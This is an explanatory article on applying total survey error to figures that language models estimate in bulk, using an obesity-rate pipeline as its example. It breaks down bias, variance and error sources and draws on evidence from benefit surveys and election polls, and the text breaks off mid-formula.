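# Total survey error applied to large-scale estimates by language models

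## What does survey error have to do with language-model estimates?

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and then writes text, including numbers, in reply to what a user types. Researchers and analysts now use these models to estimate real-world quantities in bulk, such as disease rates by country, wages by occupation, and the hours that a task takes. They mostly do so where good figures are missing or expensive, so they cannot look up how wrong the model is. Survey statisticians have faced much the same difficulty for decades. Their framework, total survey error, divides the full difference between an estimate and the truth among the stages that produced the estimate.

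Suppose a health charity wants the obesity rate of adults in every country, separately for women and men, for each year from 2000 to 2019. For 190 countries, that makes 7,600 *target quantities*, the real-world numbers the charity wants to know. The charity asks three models about each quantity, using two wordings of the question and asking each version five times, which produces 228,000 replies. It then combines the 30 replies for each quantity into one figure. The whole procedure, from the list of countries to the finished table, is an *estimation pipeline*.

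The spread of the replies doesn't measure *shared error*, which is error common to every prompt, model and run. Suppose the table gives 27% for women in one country in 2015, and all 30 replies fall between 26% and 28%. All 30 could still be wrong if the three models learned from the same old telephone survey, in which people understated their weight.

### What goes into a single reply

The text that a user sends to a model is the *prompt*, such as "What percentage of adult women in Peru were obese in 2015?" Adding a definition of obesity as a body mass index of 30 or more, and an instruction to reply with only a number, may change the answer. The model generates its reply one short piece of text at a time, sampling each piece from a set of candidates with different probabilities. *Sampling temperature* controls how random this sampling is. Near zero, the model almost always produces the most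 likely candidate. Higher values make less likely candidates more common, so the same prompt can return 27 on one run and 31 on the next. *Reasoning effort*, a setting on many recent models, controls how much intermediate working the model writes before its final answer.

Some replies contain no number. In a *refusal*, the model declines to answer, for instance on the ground that it has no reliable data for the country. Other replies give the number within a sentence, so the pipeline needs an *answer extraction* step, often a short program, to turn the text into a figure. "Roughly 25 to 30%" could become 25, 27.5 or a blank, depending on the rule. This step can change the results. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2026), in *Survey Response Generation*, studied ways of getting a model to choose among fixed answer options and found that the choice of method significantly affected simulated survey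 responses.

### Three designs

The charity uses *direct estimation*, which means it asks the model for the rate itself. *OpenEstimate* (2025), a set of test questions for language models, also asks for figures directly. Its simplest questions ask for statistics such as the mean weight of adults in the United States. Its harder ones restrict the population by up to three conditions, so the answer is unlikely to appear in the model's training text. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) is even closer to the obesity table, because it had models predict a public-opinion figure for each country. The models' errors were smaller in richer and better-connected countries.

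The charity could instead have *simulated respondents*. It would write a few hundred short descriptions of Peruvian women of various ages and occupations, have the model answer a height-and-weight question as each of them, and tally the answers as if they came from a poll. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) examined this design with 14,000 simulated respondents. They built each one from the recorded attributes of a different real participant in the European Social Survey, and compared two models' answers to 15 attitude questions with that person's own.

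In *document rating*, the model scores many items one at a time and the analyst summarises the scores. For example, a hospital might have a model mark whether each patient note describes obesity, then report the share that do. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) sets out a framework that applies to this design, called *Total Evaluation Error* after total survey error. On 141 items from a safety benchmark, with three models acting as judges, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in scores and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%.

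This section is mainly about direct estimation, but evidence from simulation and document rating also helps because all three involve prompting the same models and extracting answers from the same kind of reply. Simulation studies have the further advantage that real people have already answered the questions, so researchers can measure bias. Suchecki and Florès found that the models' average answers to a question differed from the human average by about half a standard deviation (0.44 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.50 for GPT-5-mini). Repeating the prompt added variation equal to only 12% of the differences between people that the descriptions left unexplained. The charity should worry about this combination of a large shift and small run-to-run variation.

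However, the numbers themselves do not carry over to direct estimation. A simulated population should vary as much as a real one, so answers that cluster too tightly are a fault. In direct estimation there is one true rate for Peruvian women in 2015, so tight clustering would be good if the answers were close to that rate.

### Where total survey error comes from

The framework grew out of a successful theory of sampling, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934. The theory explained how to draw a random sample from a population and work out how far the sample's result is likely to stray from the population's. In *The Roots and Evolution of the Total Survey Error Concept*, Lyberg and Stukel call it the first building block of a methodology for surveys, though they trace the idea of sampling back to the Indian epic Mahabharata.

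In *Roots and Evolution*, a lecture on the history of the field, Lyberg (2019) says that Neyman's inferences hold only if errors from sources other than sampling are very small. Statisticians doubted early on that this condition was met, but they also had a new method to promote, and Lyberg describes them as being in a "first-things-first situation". By 1944 W. Edwards Deming had listed 13 factors that affect the usefulness of a survey, including nonresponse, the influence of interviewers and processing mistakes, and had warned that it was futile to concentrate on one or two. His list left out people the survey had no means of reaching, and he did not use the term "total survey error".

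Groves and Lyberg (2010), in *Total survey error*, give the account that most later work cites. They say the concept arose as a way to attend to the gaps between the conditions under which a random sample gives unbiased estimates and the conditions under which people actually run surveys. They acknowledge that methods for estimating the separate components of error are burdensome and that most surveys don't use them. They see the framework's lasting value in survey design, where a researcher has to balance costs against several kinds of error at once. Biemer, de Leeuw and colleagues (2017), in *Total Survey Error in Practice*, add that reducing one kind of error can increase another. For example, pressing reluctant people to take part may bring in careless answers. A prompt that forbids a model to refuse could well produce careless answers too.

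*TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019) follows Groves in setting out the standard scheme, which divides the errors into two families. *Representation* errors concern who or what the data stand for. In a telephone survey of obesity, for example, some adults have no telephone (coverage error), the survey calls only some of those who do (sampling error), some of the people called hang up (nonresponse error), and the weights meant to correct these imbalances may themselves be inaccurate (adjustment error).

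*Measurement* errors are errors in the data about each person. A researcher who wants people's body mass index may instead ask whether they consider themselves overweight. This is a failure of validity, which survey methodologists also call *specification error*. People may understand a good question and still misreport their weight. Someone may then make a processing error, such as typing pounds into a column meant for kilograms. Most of these errors have some counterpart in a language-model pipeline.

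### Bias, variance and the printed margin

To add such different errors together, statisticians need a common scale. The usual one is the *mean squared error*, the average squared distance between estimate and truth over imagined repetitions of the whole procedure. It splits exactly into two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is the distance between the truth and the average result over those repetitions, so a survey that always comes out three points low has a bias of three points. *Variance* is the average squared distance of single results from their own average, and it arises when a survey comes out high one time and low the next.

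If the true obesity rate is 30% and people understate their weight enough that the telephone survey gives 27% on average, the bias is −3 percentage points, and its square is 9. For a simple random sample, the variance and the 95% margin of error that a newspaper would report both depend on the number of people surveyed.

| People in the sample | Printed margin (points) | Bias² | Variance | Mean squared error | Square root of that (points) |
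|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±2.8 | 9 | 1.97 | 10.97 | 3.3 |
| 10,000 | ±0.9 | 9 | 0.20 | 9.20 | 3.0 |
| 100,000 | ±0.3 | 9 | 0.02 | 9.02 | 3.0 |

Interviewing a hundred times as many people cuts the published margin of error to a tenth but barely changes the typical error. The larger surveys are worse in one respect, because their narrower intervals are less likely to contain the true 30%. The interval contains it roughly four times in ten with 1,000 people and almost never with 10,000. The same would happen if the charity ran each prompt 500 times instead of five, since more runs narrow the margin of error around the models' average answer without moving that average closer to the truth.

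A survey's printed margin of error normally covers sampling error alone, because the usual formula needs only the number of respondents and the spread of their answers, both of which are in the data file. Bias can't be calculated from that file, because if everyone understates their weight, the answers look just like those of a slightly lighter population. Only an outside measurement, such as a set of scales, can reveal the difference. Yet in Lyberg's table of risks for a typical survey, sampling is the only one of seven error sources with a low risk of bias, and the other six all have a high one.

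Lyberg's fuller version of the formula adds the biases from the separate sources before squaring the sum, so fixing one source of error can increase the squared bias. Suppose misreporting lowers the estimated obesity rate by 3 points and a faulty list of telephone numbers raises it by 1. The total bias is −2, and its square is 4. If a researcher repairs only the list, the total bias becomes −3 and its square rises to 9.

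Election polls show how much this omission can matter in human surveys, because the vote later supplies the true value. The blog post *survey statistics total margin of error ii* (2026) reports Shirani-Mehr and colleagues' finding that total error in polls from 1998 to 2014 was about twice what the reported margins implied. Doubling the margin would not always be enough, though. The same post relays the objection that very large samples without random selection tend to have tiny margins but larger errors than small, careful surveys. A pipeline with 228,000 replies looks more like one of those very large samples.

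Intervals computed from simulated respondents can miss the true average far more often than they should. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) used ratings of social and political groups from the American National Election Studies, a long-running US survey, and ratings that the model GPT-3.5 produced in the role of each respondent. Intervals computed from the simulated ratings as if they were real should have contained the true average 85% of the time, but did so only 3% of the time. (The share of intervals that contain the true value is called *interval coverage*, and is unrelated to the coverage of a telephone list.) GPT-3.5 is an old model, and a newer one may well have less bias, but the interval formula would still leave out whatever bias remained.

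Lyberg suggests that a survey organisation can either estimate the mean squared error itself, so that its intervals can be trusted, or reduce the other errors until variance alone approximates it reasonably well. Statisticians at the US Census Bureau hoped to do the second in the 1960s. The charity probably could not, since it has no control over what the models learned.

### From surveys to other data, and to AI

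Researchers have already applied the framework beyond surveys. In a chapter of the volume by Biemer and colleagues, Yuli Patrick Hsieh and Joe Murphy analyse studies of public opinion on Twitter and replace the usual list of errors with three components: coverage error, query error (the search terms fetch the wrong posts) and interpretation error (the analyst misreads what the posts express). Sen and colleagues extended the framework to digital traces in general, meaning the posts, likes and page views that people leave behind online. They point out that, unlike in a survey, nobody has asked the users a question, and a researcher can often collect everything on a platform, so sampling may be unnecessary.

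The obesity pipeline shares only one of these departures. The charity asks about all 7,600 quantities on its list, so it has no sampling error over that list. Sampling error is the only component that an ordinary margin of error measures, and the other components remain. Because the charity does ask questions, their wording can still introduce all the errors it does in a survey. An adaptation of total survey error for simulated respondents, called TS2E, already exists. Suchecki and Florès describe it as assigning error to the design stages of a simulation.

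In May 2026 a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) published *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026). The task force holds that total survey error still applies, but that researchers must adapt it to models that are opaque, give different answers to the same input and change without notice when a company updates them. It ranks the uses of AI by risk. Among single roles, it considers data collection the riskiest, followed by analysis, reporting and help with questionnaire design. Data collection includes simulated respondents, which in its view pose particularly serious risks to validity outside clearly labelled pretests, pilots and exploratory work. Systems that chain several roles add further risk, though the task force still considers them extremely rare.

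The task force proposes four criteria for judging any such use. Validity is whether the model is doing the intended task, and performance is how well it does it. Sensitivity is whether results hold up when prompts, inputs or models change, and reliability is whether they hold up when nothing changes. The charity could test sensitivity and reliability with the replies it already has, but to measure performance it would need some true obesity rates. Good performance elsewhere is no substitute, because the task force warns against assuming that success in one use will carry over to another, or that past success will last.

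It calls for researchers to disclose, for every study, which tasks they used AI for, how many human respondents they had, and what validation and human oversight took place, but it sets no universal pass mark. The charity's pipeline has no human respondents, so a reader of its table would have to rely on the validation.

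## Where does each kind of error enter the pipeline?

The charity's pipeline has five stages: listing the target quantities, writing a question about each, sending the questions to the models, extracting a number from every reply, and combining the numbers into one figure per quantity. Each kind of survey error has a rough counterpart at one of these stages. The last column of the table shows whether more calls (a call is one prompt sent to one model) would reduce the error.

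| Survey error | Counterpart in the pipeline | Example | Do more calls reduce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The prompt asks for a different quantity from the one the charity needs | The prompt doesn't say whether to adjust the rate for age | No |
| Frame coverage | The list omits, repeats or wrongly includes quantities | Kosovo is missing | No |
| Sampling | None, if the charity asks about the whole list | The charity asks about 50 countries and reports a world average | Only calls about further countries |
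| Nonresponse | A call yields no usable number | A model declines to give a rate for Eritrea | Partly, though a retry may bring a poor guess |
| Measurement: question | The wording moves the answer | "How widespread is obesity?" draws higher figures than "What percentage?" | Only calls with new wordings |
| Measurement: respondent, lasting | The model learned a wrong figure | All the text it saw repeats one old telephone survey | No |
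| Measurement: respondent, momentary | Random sampling of words changes the answer | 27 on one run, 31 on the next | Yes |
| Measurement: interviewer | The software around the question moves the answer | Chile's rate follows Peru's in the same message and drifts towards it | Only calls in a different order |
| Processing | The extraction step misreads the reply | A reply of 0.27, meaning 27%, enters the table as 0.27% | No |
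| Adjustment | The rule for combining replies distorts the figure | One stray reply of 270 adds 8 points to a mean of 30 replies | No, if stray replies keep coming at the same rate |

### From the list to the finished figures

Obesity rates are published in two versions. The crude rate is the share of adults who are obese. The age-standardised rate is what that share would be if every country had the same mix of ages. A charity planning clinics needs the crude rate, because it has to serve the actual population. If its prompt doesn't specify which rate it wants, all 30 replies could give the age-standardised one, which would be a specification error.

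Smith (2011), in *Refining the Total Survey Error Perspective*, warns against treating every effect of wording as error. Water boils at 212°F at sea level and at 202°F in Denver, and both readings are correct. In the 2008 General Social Survey, a long-running US study, 25.4% of people wanted more government spending on "welfare" and 70.2% wanted more on "assistance to the poor". Whether that gap counts as error depends on whether the two questions were supposed to measure the same thing. Similarly, if the charity averaged answers to a prompt asking for a crude rate with answers to one asking for an age-standardised rate, the result would estimate neither rate.

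The same problem occurs in document rating. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, had a model choose repeatedly between the same two business plans. The results were nearly identical whether the prompt asked which plan was more likely to succeed or which was the better idea, but asking which was better written shifted them by 12 to 13 percentage points. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* therefore treats prompts as interchangeable only if they keep the task, the answer format and the level of reasoning the same.

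*Frame coverage* is how completely the list matches the quantities the charity wants to draw conclusions about. Smith divides coverage failures into omissions, duplications and errant inclusions, and a list of countries can easily have all three. A list based on United Nations membership omits Kosovo. One compiled from old and new sources may include both Swaziland and Eswatini, which are the same country. South Sudan became independent in 2011, so its rows for 2000 to 2010 describe a country that did not yet exist, and a model may well supply figures for them anyway.

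Sampling error doesn't arise as long as the charity asks about its whole list, but nonresponse can remove some or all of the 30 replies for a quantity. If all 30 are missing, the gap in the table is easy to see, but a partial loss is harder to notice because the remaining replies still produce an average. Suppose two models estimate a country's rate at 25% and a third estimates it at 35%. The average is 28.3%, but if the third model refuses to answer, the average falls to 25%. If that model refuses mostly for countries with poor data, the table will show averages of three models for some countries and two for others.

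Survey methodologists trace measurement error to the question, the respondent or the interviewer. In direct estimation, the model is the respondent. The closest equivalent to an interviewer is the software that delivers the question, including any standing instructions and other text it adds to the message. *Recalibrating the Compass* (Peng and Yang, 2025) compares the model itself to an interviewer. That comparison fits the simulated surveys the paper discusses, where the model shapes what an imagined respondent says, but the charity's pipeline has no imagined respondent.

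Extraction can introduce bias. For example, a rule that always takes the lower end of a range would bias the whole table downwards. The required answer format can also affect a model's answers. Camuffo and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini whether one business plan was better than another, using several answer formats. It answered "no" almost every time in a yes-or-no format, but leaned towards "yes" on a five-point scale and when giving a probability.

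The last stage replaces the weighting that a survey organisation does after fieldwork. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026) take the median of ten runs for rating scales and the most common answer for single-choice questions. A median would protect the charity from the stray reply of 270, but it would not correct for a parser that reads every range too low.

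### Where the analogy breaks

Calling the same model again is more like interviewing the same person twice than interviewing a new person, as a survey normally would. Suchecki and Florès found little variation between runs, which is consistent with this. Giarimpampa and colleagues use repeated runs to measure a model's stability. Their models gave consistent answers about work in cybersecurity, but those answers differed systematically from the experts'.

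Two other studies also found less variety among simulated respondents than among real people. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared simulated answers with the World Values Survey. The simulated answers varied less than the real ones on every question compared, and kept about 24% of the real spread on average. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) used up to 100 answers to represent each participant in two US surveys, then looked for simulated participants with similar answer patterns. According to Suchecki and Florès, all six models left real participants without a close match. In the main settings, the models also did worse than a baseline that drew each answer independently from the real answers to that question.

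Calling more models is a better substitute for finding new respondents, but models learn from overlapping text. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) cites several studies in which different models made correlated errors. Suchecki and Florès tested two models from different companies, and both missed the human average in the same direction on 12 of 15 questions. Both overstated interest in politics, by 0.79 and 0.64 standard deviations, so averaging them would leave most of the error. But on whether most people can be trusted, one was 0.56 too low and the other 0.49 too high, so their average would almost match the human figure.

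The word "coverage" causes trouble as well. Peng and Yang use "coverage bias" for the thin representation of some groups in training data, and they compare it to a faulty sampling frame. For simulated respondents this is reasonable, because the thinly represented people really are missing from the sample. In direct estimation, the word could refer to two different problems. Kosovo may be missing from the charity's list, or Eritrea may be on the list while the models have read almost nothing about obesity there. The Eritrean case is a *knowledge gap*, and strictly it is a cause of measurement error, since the charity asks the question and gets a bad answer. (If the model refuses instead, it causes nonresponse.)

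Similarly, *A Total Statistical Error Framework for Comparing Census Data Collection Methods* (2026) treats missing a person entirely and recording a person in the wrong place as separate components of error. The charity needs to separate them too because the remedies differ. It can fix the list by adding a row for Kosovo, but it needs a better source for Eritrea.

Another difference is that a woman in a telephone survey reports her own weight, while a model gives a figure that someone else produced, often from a survey. The model's answer may therefore already contain that survey's coverage, nonresponse and measurement errors. All of these can end up in the charity's estimate even if the charity makes no mistakes.

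### A model of the errors

To see which errors averaging removes, it helps to write one reply as a sum:

answer = truth + B + S + prompt effect + model effect + quantity-by-prompt effect + quantity-by-model effect + run effect

*B* is a bias common to all quantities, such as a tendency to put obesity 2 points too low everywhere. *S* is a further error in one quantity that is shared by every prompt, model and run, such as an error caused by an unusually bad source for Peru. B and S together make up the shared error. The prompt and model effects are how much one wording or one model raises or lowers the estimates across all countries. The quantity-by-prompt and quantity-by-model effects are *interactions*, such as one model being high for Peru and low for Chile. The run effect is whatever changes when the charity repeats the same call.

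If every term except B averages zero over the quantities, prompts, models or runs that might have occurred, and these terms are independent, each contributes a *variance component*: V(S) for the quantity-specific shared error, V(p) for prompts, V(m) for models, V(qp) and V(qm) for the interactions, and V(e) for runs.

Now average the replies for one country over P prompts, M models and R runs. An error that is the same in every reply survives untouched. An error that takes several independent values has its variance divided by the number of values. The charity has 30 replies but only two prompt effects, because 15 replies share each wording, so V(p) shrinks by a factor of 2 and not 30. Ten replies share each model, which means that V(m) shrinks by 3. Only the run effect takes 30 separate values. Averaged over the countries, the result is:

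mean squared error for one quantity = B² + V(S) + V(p)/P + V(m)/M + V(qp)/P + V(qm)/M + V(e)/(P × M × R)

The charity may care more about an average over N quantities, such as the mean rate for women across 190 countries in 2015. Errors that differ independently from country to country now shrink by a further factor of N. The common bias doesn't, and neither do the prompt and model effects, because the same two wordings and three models serve every country:

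mean squared error for the mean of N quantities = B² + V(S)/N + V(p)/P + V(m)/M + V(qp)/(N × P) + V(qm)/(N × M) + V(e)/(N × P × M × R)

With some invented but plausible sizes, the two formulas give very different pictures.

| Source of error | Typical size (points) | Contribution for one country | Contribution for the mean of 190 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common bias, B | 2 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Quantity-specific shared error, S | 5 | 25.00 | 0.13 |
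| Prompt | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Model | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Quantity by prompt | 1 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Quantity by model | 3 | 3.00 | 0.02 |
| Run | 2 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Mean squared error | | 33.88 | 5.40 |
| Square root of that (points) | | 5.8 | 2.3 |

For a single country, S accounts for about three-quarters of the mean squared error. For the mean of 190 countries, S almost disappears and B accounts for about three-quarters. A charity choosing where to open a clinic therefore needs better information about particular countries. A charity publishing a worldwide average would gain more from learning that its figures are 2 points too low and adding 2 to each. Extra runs would help neither charity. Going from five runs to 500 would cut the typical error for one country from 5.82 points to 5.81.

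The estimated difference between two groups can be more accurate than the estimate for either group. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* relays a finding from six models that errors cancel when they affect two groups equally. If B and the prompt and model effects are the same for women and men, they drop out of the gap between the two worldwide averages, leaving a typical error of about half a point. But if women and men understate their weight by different amounts in the surveys the models learned from, part of the bias will remain.

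Averaging reduces S this much only if its errors are independent across quantities, which is a strong assumption here. The charity's table has 7,600 quantities, but 20 years of figures for one country may all come from the same few sources. If each country had a single error that persisted through all 20 years and for both sexes, averaging the whole table would divide V(S) by 190, not 7,600. If instead the countries formed ten equal regions and every country in a region had the same error, V(S) would contribute 2.5 to the mean squared error of the worldwide average, which is more than everything else in the last column except B.

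The sum also treats each error as a fixed amount to add, whatever the true value. Suchecki and Florès needed a scaling factor as well, because their models sometimes exaggerated the differences between kinds of people and sometimes understated them. Gemini's answers on trust varied about twice as much between descriptions of people as the typical human answer did, while its answers on interest in politics varied only 0.28 times as much. If a model understated differences in obesity between countries in the same way, its estimate would be too high for a country with a true rate of 10% and too low for one with a rate of 40%, and adding 2 points to every estimate could not correct both.

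Systematic errors like this matter most if someone analyses the table further. Camuffo and colleagues, citing earlier work, stress that even a model with 95% accuracy can bias a regression if its errors are related to the regression's variables. If the models overstate obesity in poor countries and understate it in rich ones, a study of obesity and income will estimate the wrong slope.

Morris Hansen, William Hurwitz and Max Bershad, statisticians at the US Census Bureau, published the best-known forerunner of this approach in 1961. They imagined repeating a survey under the same conditions, and they separated variation in answers that is independent between respondents from variation that respondents share, for instance because the same interviewer questioned them. An interviewer who nudges every answer upwards biases the average of 500 interviews as much as the average of 50. The charity's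 wordings affect the answers for its 190 countries in the same way.

Election polls have an error similar to the quantity-specific error. *Polling bias and undecided voter allocations* (2017) splits the error of US state polls into an election-level bias and a variance. If all the polls of one election are biased in the same direction, averaging them doesn't remove that bias, just as averaging 30 replies about Peru doesn't remove S.

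*Hidden Measurement Error* uses a similar sum for language models, with three differences that matter to the charity. It has no term for B or S, because it measures reliability and leaves correctness to be checked against outside data. It counts real differences between items as uncertainty because it estimates an average over items that might have been drawn, whereas the charity has its whole list and wants to know how countries differ. It also includes an interaction between prompt and model, for wordings that work well for one model and badly for another. Including this interaction would add V(pm)/(P × M) to both formulas above, and increasing N would not reduce it.

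The same paper treats models as fixed choices because analysts pick them deliberately. This is a fair objection to dividing V(m) by M. The charity's three models are not a random sample of all possible models, and a fourth from the same company might add very little.

### Other ways to divide the error

Camuffo and colleagues propose five sources of variance for document rating: construct, interface, model, output and aggregation. Most of these match rows in the table of survey errors. Construct problems are specification errors, interface covers prompt wording, order and layout, and output covers answer format and extraction. Aggregation also includes silent updates by the company that runs the model and small numerical differences between computers. The scheme is practical because it gives a diagnosis and a remedy for each source. Using several prompts and models, as they advise, would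 reduce several terms in the formulas. However, the scheme addresses only variance and leaves the remaining bias to methods that use validation data. It also has no category for a faulty list, since the researcher already holds the documents.

Peng and Yang list seven sources of bias and sort them into three tiers. The representational tier contains the simulated persona, the model and its training data. The procedural tier contains the prompt, the way researchers generate and select outputs, and the measures they use to judge the results. The interactional tier covers distortions that arise when several sources combine, such as a leading prompt given to a model that already favors the answer the prompt suggests.

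The persona category does not apply to direct estimation, but two of their other categories are useful to the charity. Researchers who run a prompt several times and keep the most plausible reply introduce a bias that no formula for averages will show. Evaluation also matters, because a good match on the worldwide average can hide large errors for small or poor countries. The three tiers have no clear place for refusals, misread units or the rule that combines 30 replies into one number.

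TS2E, the adaptation of total survey error for simulated respondents, follows the stages of a simulation more closely. Suchecki and Florès report that when it was tested on vote choice in the 2024 US election, the design choice with the strongest and most consistent effect was whether the personas included attitudes such as party identification. The charity doesn't have to make that choice, so it can't assume its largest error will arise at the same stage.

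Such disagreement is normal in the field. Smith observes that every major account of survey error since Deming's in 1944 has produced a different list. His own chart includes weighting twice, and he concedes that coverage could arguably be classed as a sampling frame error. He treats omissions as more serious, because researchers who leave a source off their list will underestimate the total error and do nothing to reduce that source. Someone who checked the charity's work against either the five sources or the three tiers could approve every prompt, model and parser without noticing that Kosovo was missing.

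## Which errors are largest in surveys of people?

To find out which errors are largest, researchers need to know the truth about the people in a survey. They rarely do, because surveys mostly ask about things that nobody records. Government benefits are an exception. The agency that pays them records every payment, so researchers can compare what a household reported with what it received.

### Benefit payments in New York

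Meyer and Mittag (2019) made this comparison for New York State in *An Empirical Total Survey Error Decomposition Using Data Combination*. They linked the state's records of food stamps and public assistance (cash welfare) from 2007 to 2012 to the New York households in three national surveys. The American Community Survey (ACS) is the largest of the three, the Current Population Survey (CPS) provides the official US labour statistics, and the Survey of Income and Program Participation (SIPP) follows the same households for about four years. The researchers linked the records using anonymised social security numbers, which were available for at least one person in 91 to 95% of households, depending on the survey. They then reweighted the linked households to also represent those they could not link.

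Meyer and Mittag subtracted payments to people the surveys weren't designed to cover, such as residents of group homes, so that this money wouldn't be counted as survey error. They also subtracted payments that had no usable identifier or went to people living in another state. Together, these subtractions removed 8 to 10% of food stamp dollars and 12 to 17% of public assistance dollars.

They split the remaining gap between reported and actual dollars into three parts. *Generalised coverage error* is the weighted average amount that surveyed households actually received, minus the average for all households. It combines the effects of gaps in the address list, households that refused the whole survey, and faults in the weights. *Item nonresponse error* comes from households that took part but skipped the question. The survey organisation fills in the answer of a similar household, which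 is called *imputation*, and the error is the imputed amount minus the true one. *Measurement error* is the reported amount minus the true amount among households that answered.

For example, New York households received an average of $532 a year in food stamps over the period that the CPS data cover, but the CPS estimate was $372. Coverage error added about $28, item nonresponse error subtracted $14, and measurement error subtracted $173. (The parts miss the total by a dollar because of rounding.)

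The ACS doesn't collect food stamp amounts, which leaves five cases. The table shows each error as a percentage of the dollars households actually received.

| Programme and survey | Coverage | Item nonresponse | Measurement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food stamps, CPS | +5.2 | −2.7 | −32.5 | −30.0 |
| Food stamps, SIPP | +10.7 | −1.1 | −13.9 | −4.3 |
| Public assistance, ACS | −4.5 | −2.1 | −50.5 | −57.1 |
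| Public assistance, CPS | +6.4 | +2.3 | −68.5 | −59.8 |
| Public assistance, SIPP | +10.0 | −3.1 | −65.8 | −58.9 |

Measurement error is larger than the other two parts combined in every row. The SIPP's total error for food stamps is small partly by luck, because its New York sample contained too many recipients but they reported too little, and the two errors nearly cancelled. Correcting the coverage alone would have raised the total error from 4.3% to 15%. Meyer and Mittag advise caution with this case because the SIPP's designers meant it to represent the whole country, not single states.

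Most of the missing money belonged to recipients who reported no benefit. In the CPS, these households accounted for 31.8% of all food stamp dollars and 56.4% of all public assistance dollars. Recipients who did report public assistance also understated the amount, which lowered the CPS estimate by another 18.2%. One possible reason is that recipients don't count the part of the benefit that the state often pays directly to a landlord or utility company.

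Imputation produced good averages but often got individual households wrong. In the CPS, it wrongly assigned no food stamps to some recipients, which lost 7.2% of the dollars, and wrongly assigned food stamps to other households, which added 6.3%. Across the surveys, between a quarter and three-quarters of imputed dollars went to households that received nothing from the programme. Similarly, if the charity used Ethiopia's obesity rate to fill a gap for Eritrea, its worldwide average might still be accurate while its figure for Eritrea was badly wrong.

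### Two decades of income reports

New York's two programmes could be unusual, since both carry some stigma. Meyer, Mittag and colleagues (2026) therefore extended the method to eighteen kinds of income and programme receipt in *The Anatomy and Evolution of Survey Error*. They linked more than two decades of administrative records to the CPS's annual income supplement, the official source of US income and poverty statistics.

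Each source of error was measured in two ways. Bias is the net error in the total, so mistakes in opposite directions cancel. Absolute error is the sum of the sizes of all the mistakes. If one household leaves out $1,000 and another reports $1,000 too much, the bias is zero and the absolute error is $2,000. For nearly half of the eighteen variables, bias exceeded 40% and absolute error exceeded 80% of the true total.

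The largest source of bias was again the failure of people who answered the question to report income or benefits they had received. These omissions also affect the imputed values, because the survey organisation fills in each missing answer with another household's answer, which may also omit a benefit. Meyer and colleagues conclude that survey organisations would gain more from better reporting than from higher response rates.

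Absolute error tended to rise over the two decades even where bias stayed stable, and the national totals alone would not have shown this.

*What leads to measurement errors?* (Celhay, Meyer and Mittag, 2024) used the New York links to study why people misreport after agreeing to answer. Memory was one reason. Recipients were more likely to omit a benefit the longer ago they had received it, and some former recipients reported payments that had ended before the period in question. Households that depended heavily on benefits reported them more accurately. Stigma also seems to matter. Recipients in areas where many others received benefits were more likely to report their own, but only in interviews and not on self-completed forms. The researchers consider these explanations likely but not proven, since they observed differences between households rather than creating them in an experiment.

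### Response rates and bias

Low response rates get more attention than misreporting, partly because they are easy to calculate. US government quality standards often refer to them. But a response rate shows only how many people are missing, and the bias also depends on how those people differ from the ones who answered:

nonresponse bias = covariance between the answer and the probability of responding ÷ average probability of responding

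The covariance is positive if people with higher values are more likely to respond, negative if they are less likely, and zero if the two are unrelated. Suppose 20% of adults receive a benefit. If recipients and everyone else both respond at a rate of 10%, the survey should find that about 20% receive it. If 60% of recipients and 80% of everyone else respond, the overall response rate is much higher, at 76%, but the estimate falls to 15.8%.

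Evidence from real surveys is mixed on whether lower response rates go with more bias. According to the US National Academies, Groves and Peytcheva's 2008 compilation of 59 specialised studies found very little correlation between the nonresponse rate and nonresponse bias. *Against All Odds*, a paper on how well random samples withstand falling response rates, cites both this result and Cornesse and Bosnjak's 2018 meta-analysis of 69 papers, which found that higher response rates went with less bias.

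Both findings are compatible with the formula. A very high response rate limits nonresponse bias. If only 1% of people are missing, their absence can't change an estimated percentage by more than one point. At the response rates most surveys achieve, the bias can be large or zero.

Recruiting reluctant households raises the response rate but can make the answers less accurate. Celhay and colleagues found that households that refused to answer more of a survey's other questions were more likely to misreport their benefits.

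### Election polls

Election polls can be checked against the final results of hundreds of races, though not against a record for each household, as benefit surveys can. In *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues compared 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of campaigns with the results of 608 state-level races for president, senator and governor. The root mean squared error was 3.5 percentage points, while random sampling alone would produce about 2 points.

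The usual 95% intervals contained the actual result for 88% of presidential polls, 74% of polls for governor and 73% of Senate polls. The presidential polls may have done better because turnout is easier to predict in those races, or because pollsters spend more on them.

Across all the races, the errors centred on zero, so the polls did not consistently favour either party. But polls of the same race tended to miss in the same direction, by about 2 points on average. If these shared errors follow a bell curve, they account for about half of the mean squared error, and ordinary sampling for about a third. The rest would come from weighting and differences in method between pollsters. On these figures, averaging ten polls of one race would reduce the typical error only from 3.5 points to about 2.6.

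Because ballots are secret, we can't tell from election results how much of the shared error came from who answered and how much from what they said. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues mainly suspect the first. More than 90% of the people pollsters try to reach don't respond, different pollsters have trouble reaching the same groups, and they use similar rules to guess who will vote. Late changes of mind are a less likely explanation, since the typical error was about the same a month before the election as a week before.

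### When a very large sample misleads

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives an exact formula for the error that arises when some people are missing from a dataset:

error in the average = ρ × √((N − n) / n) × σ

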